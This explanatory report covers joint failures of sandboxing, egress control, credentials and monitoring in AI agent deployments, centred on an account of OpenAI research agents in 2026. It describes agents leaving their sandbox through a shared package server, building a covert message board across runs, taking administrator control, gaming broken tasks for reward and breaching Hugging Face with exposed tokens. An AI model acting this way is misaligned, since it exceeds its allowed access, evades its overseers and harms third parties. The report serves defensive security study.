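# How network isolation, credential handling and monitoring fail together in AI agent deployments

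## The controls around an AI agent and what each is meant to stop

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through the many steps of a task on its own. Companies use agents to write and repair software, answer customers and move data between business systems. AI laboratories also run them in large numbers during training and testing. Because an agent can take actions as well as write text, organisations use controls that limit which computers it can reach and what its passwords and keys can open. They also monitor the agent and have staff who can halt it.

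In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, more than one of these controls failed. One incident began at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its technical report, OpenAI had isolation, network restrictions and monitoring in place at the time.

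### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called a harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions to form a prompt, which it sends to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer with no tool call in it. A single user request may set off hundreds of tool calls.

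Nobody writes out these steps in advance, so an operator has no fixed script to approve. Any text that enters the prompt along the way, such as a web page or a README file, can also change what the model requests next. When someone plants instructions in such text, security researchers call it prompt injection. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the surrounding system must validate before running.

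An agent with no network access and no credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity or grant access) would be fairly safe but of little use. Modern software relies on packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries, and the data worth working on usually sits behind a login. OpenAI gave up some safety for usefulness in its research environment. It gave agents a command line, a browser and the means to install packages, and it made network rules stricter or looser depending on what each workload needed.

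### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to install a date-handling package for a shop's ordering software, and then to correct the delivery dates of forty orders in the shop's database.

The model requests an install command, and the harness starts it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added, and the same limits apply to every process it starts. The sandbox checks file paths and network destinations but not whether a change is good, so an agent can write a damaging bug into the ordering software without breaking these limits.

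The boundary also has gaps users may not expect. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file tools and its connectors to other services run outside it. Codex has a similar limit, according to Bolin. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and if a required component is missing, the program by default runs without the sandbox. Sandboxes also differ in strength. Anthropic explains in its guide to secure deployment that an ordinary container shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code out, whereas a virtual machine runs its own kernel.

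The install command now has to fetch the package from somewhere, and egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. The simplest rule is to allow none, which is the default for Codex on a developer's own machine, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The usual compromise is an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and blocks all others. For Codex tasks that run in the cloud, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* provides a ready-made list of about 70 domains that software projects commonly need. It includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, each of which carries material from many unrelated people.

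An egress rule can often do little more than check a destination against the list of allowed ones. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy, a server that passes requests on, cannot read the contents unless the organisation sets it up to decrypt them. Claude Code's standard proxy relies on the hostname that the requesting program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox could use this to reach hosts that are not on the list. GitHub says the firewall around its Copilot coding agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

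Some organisations leave the public registries off the list and instead allow one internal address, that of a package proxy. This is an internal server that fetches and stores software packages so that sandboxes need not contact the internet. JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, part of the manual for the package server Artifactory, describes how the server fetches a requested file from the remote source if it does not already hold it, then keeps a copy. The research environment at OpenAI worked this way, partly to reduce direct outside access and partly for reliability. The proxy can check whether the caller may use it and whether the requested package exists, but fetching and storing a package does not establish that its code is safe.

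A second difficulty with a package proxy is that the sandbox still has a route to the internet, through another machine. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that every service on an allowlist has its own connections, and a workload that takes over the service gains all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the one supporting service that the sandbox had to be able to contact.

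Installing the package can itself run code. npm, the standard package tool for JavaScript, used to run a package's own scripts automatically during installation, so permitting a download also let a stranger's program run. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the end of that default. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs such scripts only if the project has explicitly allowed them. This check doesn't cover the library's ordinary code, which still runs whenever the ordering software calls it.

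The second half of the request, updating the forty delivery dates, may run entirely outside the sandbox. Most database software does not use the proxy, so it cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted host. Anthropic's documented workaround is to run the script outside the sandbox with the user's full access and a prompt asking the user to approve each run. The file and network limits that applied to the installation then do not apply to the database update, which leaves only the approval prompt and the credential as controls.

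### Why a valid credential proves so little

A bearer token is a string of characters that many online services accept as permission to carry out a request. Under the internet standard on the subject, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who holds the token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without having to prove anything else. The server refuses a token that is expired, revoked or malformed, or whose scope, the range of operations it covers, is too narrow for the request. Otherwise, the server carries out the request.

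Those checks do not cover how the holder got the token or whether its owner wanted the operation done. An exposed credential, meaning a working one that its owner has left where others can find it, therefore passes them. A legitimately issued credential can also be used for a purpose that nobody intended. In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI used a shared credential, which they had for fetching packages, to leave one another notes on the package server, and they did not need to exploit any vulnerability.

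The standard safeguard is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. For the shop, that might mean a credential that can change only the delivery-date column of one table and expires within the hour. An agent with that credential cannot delete the customer list. It can still write wrong dates into forty thousand orders when only forty need changing, because its permission covers every row. Anthropic also recommends keeping the credential outside the agent's environment, in a proxy that adds it to outgoing requests. The agent then has no credential to copy or leak, but it can still send a bad request, and the proxy will add the credential to it.

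### Permitted connections and permitted actions

Network rules have the same weakness. An egress rule controls where an agent can connect, but not what it does there. If github.com is permitted, the agent can download a library from it or upload the shop's customer list to it. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on its allowlist. Some products offer finer control. Codex, for example, can limit an agent to the types of web request that normally only read data, and block the types that send or change it. This separates most downloads from most uploads, but it also breaks any task that has to send data.

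Finer rules are less effective against harm that comes from a combination of actions, each of which the agent is authorised to take. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) puts this problem near the centre of agent security. The shop's agent, for example, may have good reason to read order records and to publish code to a public repository. If it copies some of the records into a test file and publishes that file with the code, customers' addresses are on the internet. Neither control malfunctions in this case, because the database accepts a valid credential and the firewall allows a connection to a permitted host.

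### Logs, alerts and people

Monitoring means recording and examining activity to detect harmful actions that the other controls let through. It starts with logs. The proxy can log every address the agent contacts, and the database can log every change and the credential used to make it. The controls themselves limit what these logs can show. A log of encrypted traffic records the destination but not the content. Where many agents share one credential, as OpenAI's research workloads did by design, an investigator cannot tell from the credential alone which agent acted.

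An alert is a notice that software sends when the records match a pattern someone has chosen. When the firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent blocks a request, the system posts a warning with the blocked address and the command on the page where developers review the agent's work. This helps reviewers, but a warning like this would not have appeared in the example, because the customers' addresses went out through a permitted request.

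A person then has to read the alert, interpret it and act on it. To act, they need stop authority, which is the recognised right and practical means to halt an agent's work. They must also judge that halting is warranted, and they can get this wrong even if every earlier step worked. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

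People also approve commands before they run, but users who click "approve" again and again pay less attention to what they are approving. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. A developer who has already accepted nine prompts that afternoon may well accept the tenth, for the database script, without noticing that the script updates every order in the table.

### Defence in depth and its condition

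Security engineers sort these controls by when they act. Preventive controls, such as the sandbox, the egress rule, the credential check and the approval prompt, block an action before it happens. Detection uses logs and alerts to find an action that has begun or finished. Containment stops an incident from spreading, for example by ending runs, revoking credentials or cutting network links. It depends on detection, because people revoke a credential only when they have some reason to suspect it, and it does not undo what has already happened. Revoking the shop's database password would protect the remaining orders but would not correct the wrong dates.

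Defence in depth means layering such controls so that whatever gets past one meets another. Dehghantanha considers it mandatory for agents because no single safeguard is reliable against the worst inputs. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its review of the July incident, and added that the layers must be independent as well as overlapping, across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that if one fails the others still work.

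Several layers of control can all depend on the same component. For example, the proxy that Anthropic recommends for holding keys can also enforce the allowlist and log every request. One good reason to build it this way is that a single well-guarded store of credentials is easier to protect than copies scattered among many agents. But an intruder who took control of the proxy would get past the allowlist and have the keys, and might be able to tamper with the log. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or shared dependency disables several controls at once. It makes joint failure much more likely than one would expect from each control's separate record.

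Layers can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Claude Code restricts file access and network destinations separately, and an administrator can switch off the file limits alone. Anthropic cautions that effective sandboxing needs both. A compromised agent could send out secret keys it finds in files if there were no network limits, or alter the system to gain network access if there were no file limits.

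Chu presents a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The theorem applies to layers defined as having separate trust boundaries, but layers in working systems are less cleanly separated. For example, a network log may show that someone is using a stolen database password from an unfamiliar address. The theorem is still a good reason not to expect an egress rule to catch the misuse of a valid credential.

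### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Agents in commercial products usually have additional safeguards closer to the model. At OpenAI, these include classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI says research workloads often lack these safeguards.

Developers deliberately leave out some safeguards when they test for dangerous capabilities. ExploitGym, the test behind the July incident, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A classifier that blocked the attempt would prevent that measurement, which OpenAI needs to decide how strong a released model's safeguards should be. So it ran the test without its production classifiers, and the models also lacked the production instructions and the reviewing model. Only the sandbox, the network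 rules, the credentials and the on-call staff remained to contain a highly capable model whose assigned task was to break into software.

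## OpenAI's research environment, April to 7 July 2026: warnings before the breach

The controls OpenAI relied on for its July test had been failing since the spring. Between 20 April and 7 July 2026, agents in the company's research environment used its package server to leave messages, then to reach the internet, and finally took administrator control of it. Staff noticed parts of this at least three times. The activity continued after the first two warnings, and after the third OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests.

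Nearly everything public about these weeks comes from OpenAI. The company gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, then released its technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The main outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried it out with the safety organisation Redwood Research. Almost all the agent transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so what is known about staff knowledge in May and June depends on OpenAI's account.

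### One server behind many sandboxes

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container. Some runs had no internet access, while others could browse through WebCache, a service that fetched web content under centrally enforced rules. Packages came through a proxy called Artifactory. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its benchmark environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages.

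OpenAI says it designed these controls to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and difficulty telling which model had done what on the network. The last concern is hard to reconcile with its decision to give many workloads the same Artifactory credential. Sharing one credential was simple, and it may have seemed to carry little risk because it was for downloading public packages. OpenAI's timeline calls it a "reader" credential, but workloads that held it could also leave text on the server, where other workloads could find it.

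OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation from one another. It does train models to divide work among several agents, but it gives them a dedicated tool for that and enables it only for some tasks. The sandboxes kept the runs apart, but all of them used Artifactory. According to METR, Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate. An agent could see traces of what other agents were installing even before any of them tried to communicate.

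### Blocked tasks and the first notes

The first known sign of trouble came on 20 April, when agents wrote a file of their own to Artifactory. OpenAI does not say what task they were doing or why they wrote it. The events it can explain began in May, during training. In training, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards that make successful behaviour more likely.

On 8 May, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept looking for a way round the problem, and Artifactory was one of the few tools it could reach. It attempted server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly. The attempt failed, but the agent wrote a file to the server in the process.

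Four days later, an agent in a different run needed a protein database file that was missing. Its logged reasoning shows that it considered whether an agent in another environment might have the file, but thought this unlikely. It left a note on Artifactory asking any agent that found the file to upload it. By 13 May, other agents were finding similar notes and adding their own. OpenAI calls the result a message board, and the agents needed only the shared credential to create it.

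Another agent in the same experiment needed the same protein file but had internet access through WebCache. Five days after the spreadsheet task, when public searches failed, it tried to find the file on Hugging Face using a login token that one of the site's users had left exposed online.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses the Black Hat talk to date the start of the first training run to 7 May. He writes that OpenAI began training a second, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and that this model could read notes left by agents running earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), based on the same talk, describes only one model, which OpenAI began testing on 7 May. Willison's version fits better with OpenAI's later statement that it trained several new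 research models in May and June.

### Late May: the first warning

On 26 May, agents succeeded with the type of request forgery that had failed on 8 May, partly by using information from the message board. They could now reach the internet through Artifactory, although their sandboxes still had no direct access.

The same evening, agents in another workload reached outside systems through WebCache. They found six exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, then used them to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for further web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the July breach. It was still a failure of egress control, because a service meant to give agents access to web content also carried requests that made changes on an outside platform.

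Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. This is the earliest warning the company acknowledges. It has not named the team, said which route to the internet the team noticed, or described any action that followed. Agents kept using both the board and the Artifactory route in June.

The agents may also have been using a channel outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents spent about two months exchanging messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Its source, a group of independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective, attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. OpenAI left the wiki out of its August report. According to Willison, the edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison infers from the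 timing that OpenAI had shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company had another reason in June to ask whether agents were communicating across runs.

### June: from relay to administrator

During June, agents began to use Artifactory to reach systems inside OpenAI as well as outside it. On 12 June, they made Artifactory send a request to its own internal interface and received a reply. By 17 June, they were exchanging messages on a second Artifactory instance. On the morning of 26 June, agents used the board to share technical details of how to make the server send requests for them.

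That evening, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation took over the server. An old Artifactory feature for renewing access tokens had a previously unknown flaw in how it checked them. Agents that started with the shared credential used this flaw to obtain an administrator's credential. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. On 29 June, they began running their own code on the server through plug-ins, which are small programs that extend Artifactory.

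Artifactory connected to the internet, issued and checked credentials, and stored files that many runs could see. Each function was ordinary for a package server, but together they let an agent find a weakness and post it for agents in other runs to use. Isolating each sandbox more strictly would not have stopped this while they all had to use the same server.

### 27 June: the alert and the decision to continue

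The day after the takeover, the monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. It had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

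OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. One possible explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so once the alert was linked to that test, signs of an attack may have looked like expected behavior. But the test gives each agent a particular piece of software to attack, and OpenAI's internal network was not the target.

The responders also seem to have missed the previous evening's takeover, because OpenAI first describes evidence of it in its account of 5 July. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented the agents from running code on the server two days later. But it would not have removed the new administrator accounts or the notes, which would have remained on Artifactory for agents in other runs.

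### 4 to 7 July: outage, repair and restart

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and the company's timeline records a security incident at 19:50 UTC that day. WIRED pointed out that OpenAI has not explained the delay between the outage and the alert. The delay was less than a day, according to the published times.

This time, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, plug-ins that could run commands, and changes to the server's configuration. They concluded that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. Later that day, OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials.

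A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable token feature and limited the types of request agents could make. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. The rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed or why communication between agents mattered.

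These repairs were sensible for a server that an intruder had broken into. They closed the known route to administrator access, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed later on 6 July. But Artifactory still had its own internet connection and did not keep its users' activity fully separate. OpenAI had also trained the new research model while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and deleting the notes could not undo anything the model had learned.

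Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to Axios, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents again reached the public internet through it. Over the following days, they used that access to break into Hugging Face.

### The tasks that no model had solved

Both the spreadsheet task and the search for the protein file began with work that an agent could not complete. ExploitGym had a similar problem on a larger scale. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve a short string of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators suspected that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI checked its own results and found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%).

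Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to OpenAI's blog post, the figure covers the board during the Hugging Face incident in July, so it does not describe the earlier board that the rebuild cleared. Taken at face value, it means an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one a model had solved before.

The figure is strong evidence that task difficulty and use of the board were correlated, but it doesn't show why. A task that no model has solved may be very hard but still possible. Under METR's stricter definition, a task is impossible if nobody can exploit the target software through the specified vulnerability. METR's investigators found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given such impossible tasks.

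Time may also explain part of the pattern, since an agent that is stuck may work for much longer than one that solves its task quickly, and so have more chance to explore its surroundings. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when it allowed them more reasoning. It had given some agents far more reasoning than its commercial products provide, to measure the models' maximum ability.

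Training probably made things worse. In one task, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges on the machine, used them to change the time and received a reward. OpenAI later found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. Rewards for getting round a broken task are a plausible cause of the increase, though a rise in one training run does not show how much they contributed.

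The two kinds of blocked task also call for different repairs. OpenAI could have looked for missing files and dead links before training began, although it says the scale of its training runs makes it difficult to catch every fault. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym are harder to identify because, as METR notes, even experts cannot always tell whether a given vulnerability is exploitable.

### Escalation or detection

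The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI staff had failed to notice the agents' behaviour for weeks. OpenAI's report later that month complicated this account by disclosing the observations of late May and 27 June.

IANS, a firm that advises security professionals, quotes the security researcher Jake Williams in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Williams argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and still failed to add monitoring that would catch further attacks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised the existing monitoring, which did not alert the researchers running the evaluation to what their agents were doing.

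The dates in OpenAI's report support a different answer for each type of activity.

| What the agents did | First known case | First known notice by staff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own files to Artifactory | 20 April | Late May, as message-board activity | About five weeks |
| Left messages for other agents | 12 May | Late May | About two weeks |
| Reached the internet through Artifactory | 26 May | Late May or 27 June | Between a few days and a month |
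| Took administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | Nine days |

The message board is the strongest evidence that escalation failed. Staff identified it twice, about a month apart, and neither discovery reached the leaders who handled the July outage. When WIRED asked why, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. If the leaders had known, when they decided to restart, that separate runs were sharing their discoveries, they would have had reason to treat the incident as more than one compromised server.

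The administrator takeover, by contrast, suggests a failure of detection. Agents controlled the server for nine days, and staff found out only after heavy use had made it fail, so they could not have escalated the compromise earlier. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff would have discovered the takeover on 5 July if the agents had put less load on the server.

OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitoring software on these evaluations, though doing so might have helped. The software checks the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of misconduct, and it covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most internal use of coding agents. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the relevant training runs, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

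OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved the software's ability to spot this type of behaviour after learning what the agents had done, so the result is weak evidence of what the software would have caught in May or June.

On 27 June the tool worked, and responders correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board. They then judged that the run could continue, so the decision was not simply a failure to escalate. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the on-call staff had lacked them.

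Escalation also might not have changed the outcome. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, but they did learn that Artifactory had suffered an administrator-level compromise, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations two days later. The claim that escalation failed more than detection is persuasive for the message board but not for the whole period, because staff detected the takeover late and even the signs they did recognise did not lead them to halt the tests for long.

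### How much depended on hindsight

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI thus accepted only in the blog post that staff ought to have acted on what they had seen.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had also addressed what the company knew in early July, in a post earlier in August that WIRED quoted. He wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the investigators' theory at the time was very different from what the company now knows. This agrees with OpenAI's statement about its incident leaders, but it cannot be true of everyone at the company, because responders had identified the message board on 27 June.

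Some of what followed was hard to foresee. OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and responders in May and June had no precedent for it. They also could not have known about still undiscovered flaws in Artifactory.

But the team that saw disallowed internet access in late May did not need to predict any of this, because uncontrolled outbound traffic was already one of the dangers OpenAI had designed the environment to prevent. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating across runs and using a shared server to move through the internal network. That was enough to justify pausing the run while they examined the server, where the agents had created two administrator accounts the evening before.

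## The breach of Hugging Face, 8 to 23 July 2026

Within about a day of the restart, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had internet access again. Over the next five days they took over an application hosted by the cloud company Modal, and from there they entered Hugging Face's production environment, the live systems that run its public service. Each step relied on a different weakness, and several were outside OpenAI's control.

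Both companies have published detailed accounts of the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dated 27 July, reconstructs it from logs, and OpenAI's technical report covers both ends of it. The two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

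### Out through the rebuilt server

On 8 July, agents first got through the rebuilt Artifactory server to an outside page, a public bug tracker. The repairs of 6 July had left other flaws in the server that were still unknown. By 16:01 UTC that day, agents had also started a new message board on the server.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but they did not cover the neighbouring Artifactory server, and the agent reached the internet through it.

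An egress rule for Artifactory itself would have stopped the breach at this step. The server needed to contact package registries, but a separate firewall could have blocked all other outbound connections, including those to the bug tracker and the application at Modal. A stricter option was to stock the server with approved packages and cut its outside connection, though tasks that needed any other package would then have failed. OpenAI has since moved towards the stricter option by barring high-risk workloads from any direct or indirect route to the internet and allowing them only a cached service for specific needs.

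### An open application at Modal

Modal rents out computing power for customers to run their own code. One customer used it to host a public application for CyberGym, another benchmark of hacking ability. The application ran code that people submitted. OpenAI says the application did not require authentication, although its timeline also records agents sharing an API key for it. Agents used the application to run commands and then gained root access (full administrative control) inside the customer's container.

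They now had a computer on the open internet, outside OpenAI's network, and used it as a base for the rest of the attack. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze, puts the first root commands on that computer at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first code execution to 08:30 and the first confirmed root access to 11:34. The companies worked from different logs, which may explain the gap.

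The weak point was one Modal customer's application. Modal's own platform was not breached. Hugging Face corrected its account to make this clear, as Forlini reported, and Modal says the isolation between its customers held.

A login requirement would have been the simplest way to stop the agents at this point. The application's owner could also have blocked outgoing connections from the container, since it ran code from strangers. That would have made the container far less useful to an intruder as a base. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have applied these safeguards.

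### Fourteen exposed tokens

Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. On the morning of 10 July, one of them found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform as well as read from it, then posted the tokens on the message board for agents in other runs.

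Agents also used exposed credentials to get into other services. OpenAI said in late July that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services, according to Forlini. One account was with a file-storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The credential for that account was in a public archive of leaked text, and agents used the account from 9 to 13 July to store stolen credentials and attack material.

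OpenAI's agents had used exposed Hugging Face tokens before and probed the site through hijacked accounts as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

Hugging Face could have made the 14 tokens useless by scanning public datasets for them and revoking any it found. The users could have limited the damage with tokens that expired quickly or allowed only reading. But the tokens may have been the easiest part of the breach for the agents to replace, because anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset. Revoking the tokens would have cut off access to the users' accounts but would not necessarily have prevented an upload.

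### Unsafe processing of datasets

Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets automatically, for example to show visitors the first few rows. Programs called workers do this inside the production environment. The agents found flaws in how the workers handled a dataset's contents and settings.

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a dataset an agent had uploaded caused a worker to return files from its own machine, including production credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face checked the remote addresses a dataset could load data from, but not local files. Within half an hour, agents had posted the credentials on the message board.

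At 16:07 the same day, an agent exploited a more serious flaw to run its own commands on a worker. The flaw was template injection, in which software treats text supplied by a user as instructions.

Fixing either flaw would have closed one way in. A more general safeguard is to treat every uploaded file as hostile and open it in a sandbox with no valuable credentials and no route to other internal systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that agent sandboxes have no path to production credentials or the open internet, and the same rule suits a worker that opens uploaded files. An intruder could still have taken over a worker isolated this way, but would have found little there to use.

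### Credentials that opened further systems

Hugging Face runs these workers on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across groups of machines called clusters. Least privilege can keep the takeover of one worker from endangering a whole cluster, as it did when an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model took over a worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine underneath. The credentials let the agent read details of that machine, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

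Other agents found credentials with much broader powers. One agent gained root access on a production machine and, late on 11 July, obtained the credential of a connector that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. According to noze, a provisioning error had given the connector's account full administrator rights. That one credential therefore opened several internal clusters.

The secrets stored in the clusters gave access to still more systems. OpenAI lists database passwords, a private key for source code repositories, tokens for Hugging Face's messaging platform and dozens of keys for outside services. The clusters also held a key for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects its staff and machines. Agents used this key to connect the container at Modal to the VPN.

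Network rules restricted access to the source code from outside the VPN. Once agents had both the VPN key and the code-repository key, those rules no longer kept them out. Both keys came from secrets stored in the production clusters, so the network control and the credential control failed for the same reason.

Correct permissions on the connector would have blocked the route that gave agents administrator rights across clusters. Storing the VPN and source-code keys where access to the dataset workers could not lead to them would have contained the rest of the breach. Hugging Face could also have stopped containers from contacting the cloud provider's metadata service, which provides a machine's credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked this access across the whole cluster only after the incident.

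noze argues that the chain broke on identities rather than on code, because ordinary misconfigurations turned a compromise into a serious incident. This is a good description of how the agents spread through Hugging Face. It fits their entry less well, since they needed previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and further flaws in dataset processing before any of the stored credentials came within reach.

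A safeguard that would have broken this chain might not have stopped the agents for long. They had found a new way out of Artifactory less than two days after OpenAI closed the old one. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Agents can test more paths than a human intruder and replace failed ones faster, so closing any one path helps a defender less.

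### How far the agents got

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They gained root access on at least one production machine and administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, and created a highly privileged container in another.

They went from running code on a single worker to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters in less than 13 hours. Much of this may have happened sooner. noze puts the theft of the connector's credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, about six and a half hours after the first command on a worker. OpenAI places the credential's use around midnight.

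The known harm to customers was much smaller than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read records of search queries, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

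Agents gained the ability to change Hugging Face's source code. They modified a private repository and proposed a change that triggered an automated test, but the change never reached released software. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found its published packages and container images intact.

Some stolen material became public because the agents stored it in public Hugging Face repositories. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article based on a threat-intelligence company's data, describes two such repositories. The company's monitoring system retrieved 510 of the 544 objects it found there, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. The uploads span less than nine hours across 11 and 12 July. They give some outside confirmation of the two companies' accounts and show that at least one third party obtained files the agents had taken.

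### What the count of 17,600 actions covers

Hugging Face reports about 17,600 attacker actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Its companion page replaying the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, in about 6,280 groups. During its response, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from the container at Modal. It matched the log entries to commands and test submissions, then compared them with records from its own systems.

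Most of the actions in the total failed, according to Forlini, and some were not aimed at Hugging Face. The 3,779 actions on 9 July mainly concerned escaping OpenAI's environment and setting up a way to control the attack, according to noze's summary. Activity peaked at 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, on 11 July, when agents broke into the production workers.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR and Redwood Research. Their three investigators had six days at OpenAI, worked with incomplete data and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. OpenAI agreed the review's scope with them and could redact non-public information. The investigators did not assess how far the compromise extended or how well safeguards worked.

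The 17,613 actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents. This is very few for agents whose transcripts the investigators describe as extremely long, so Hugging Face's logs probably contain only part of what the agents did. Some of the traffic also went through Artifactory and other relays, and may not have left a trace on the container at Modal.

### Detection at Hugging Face

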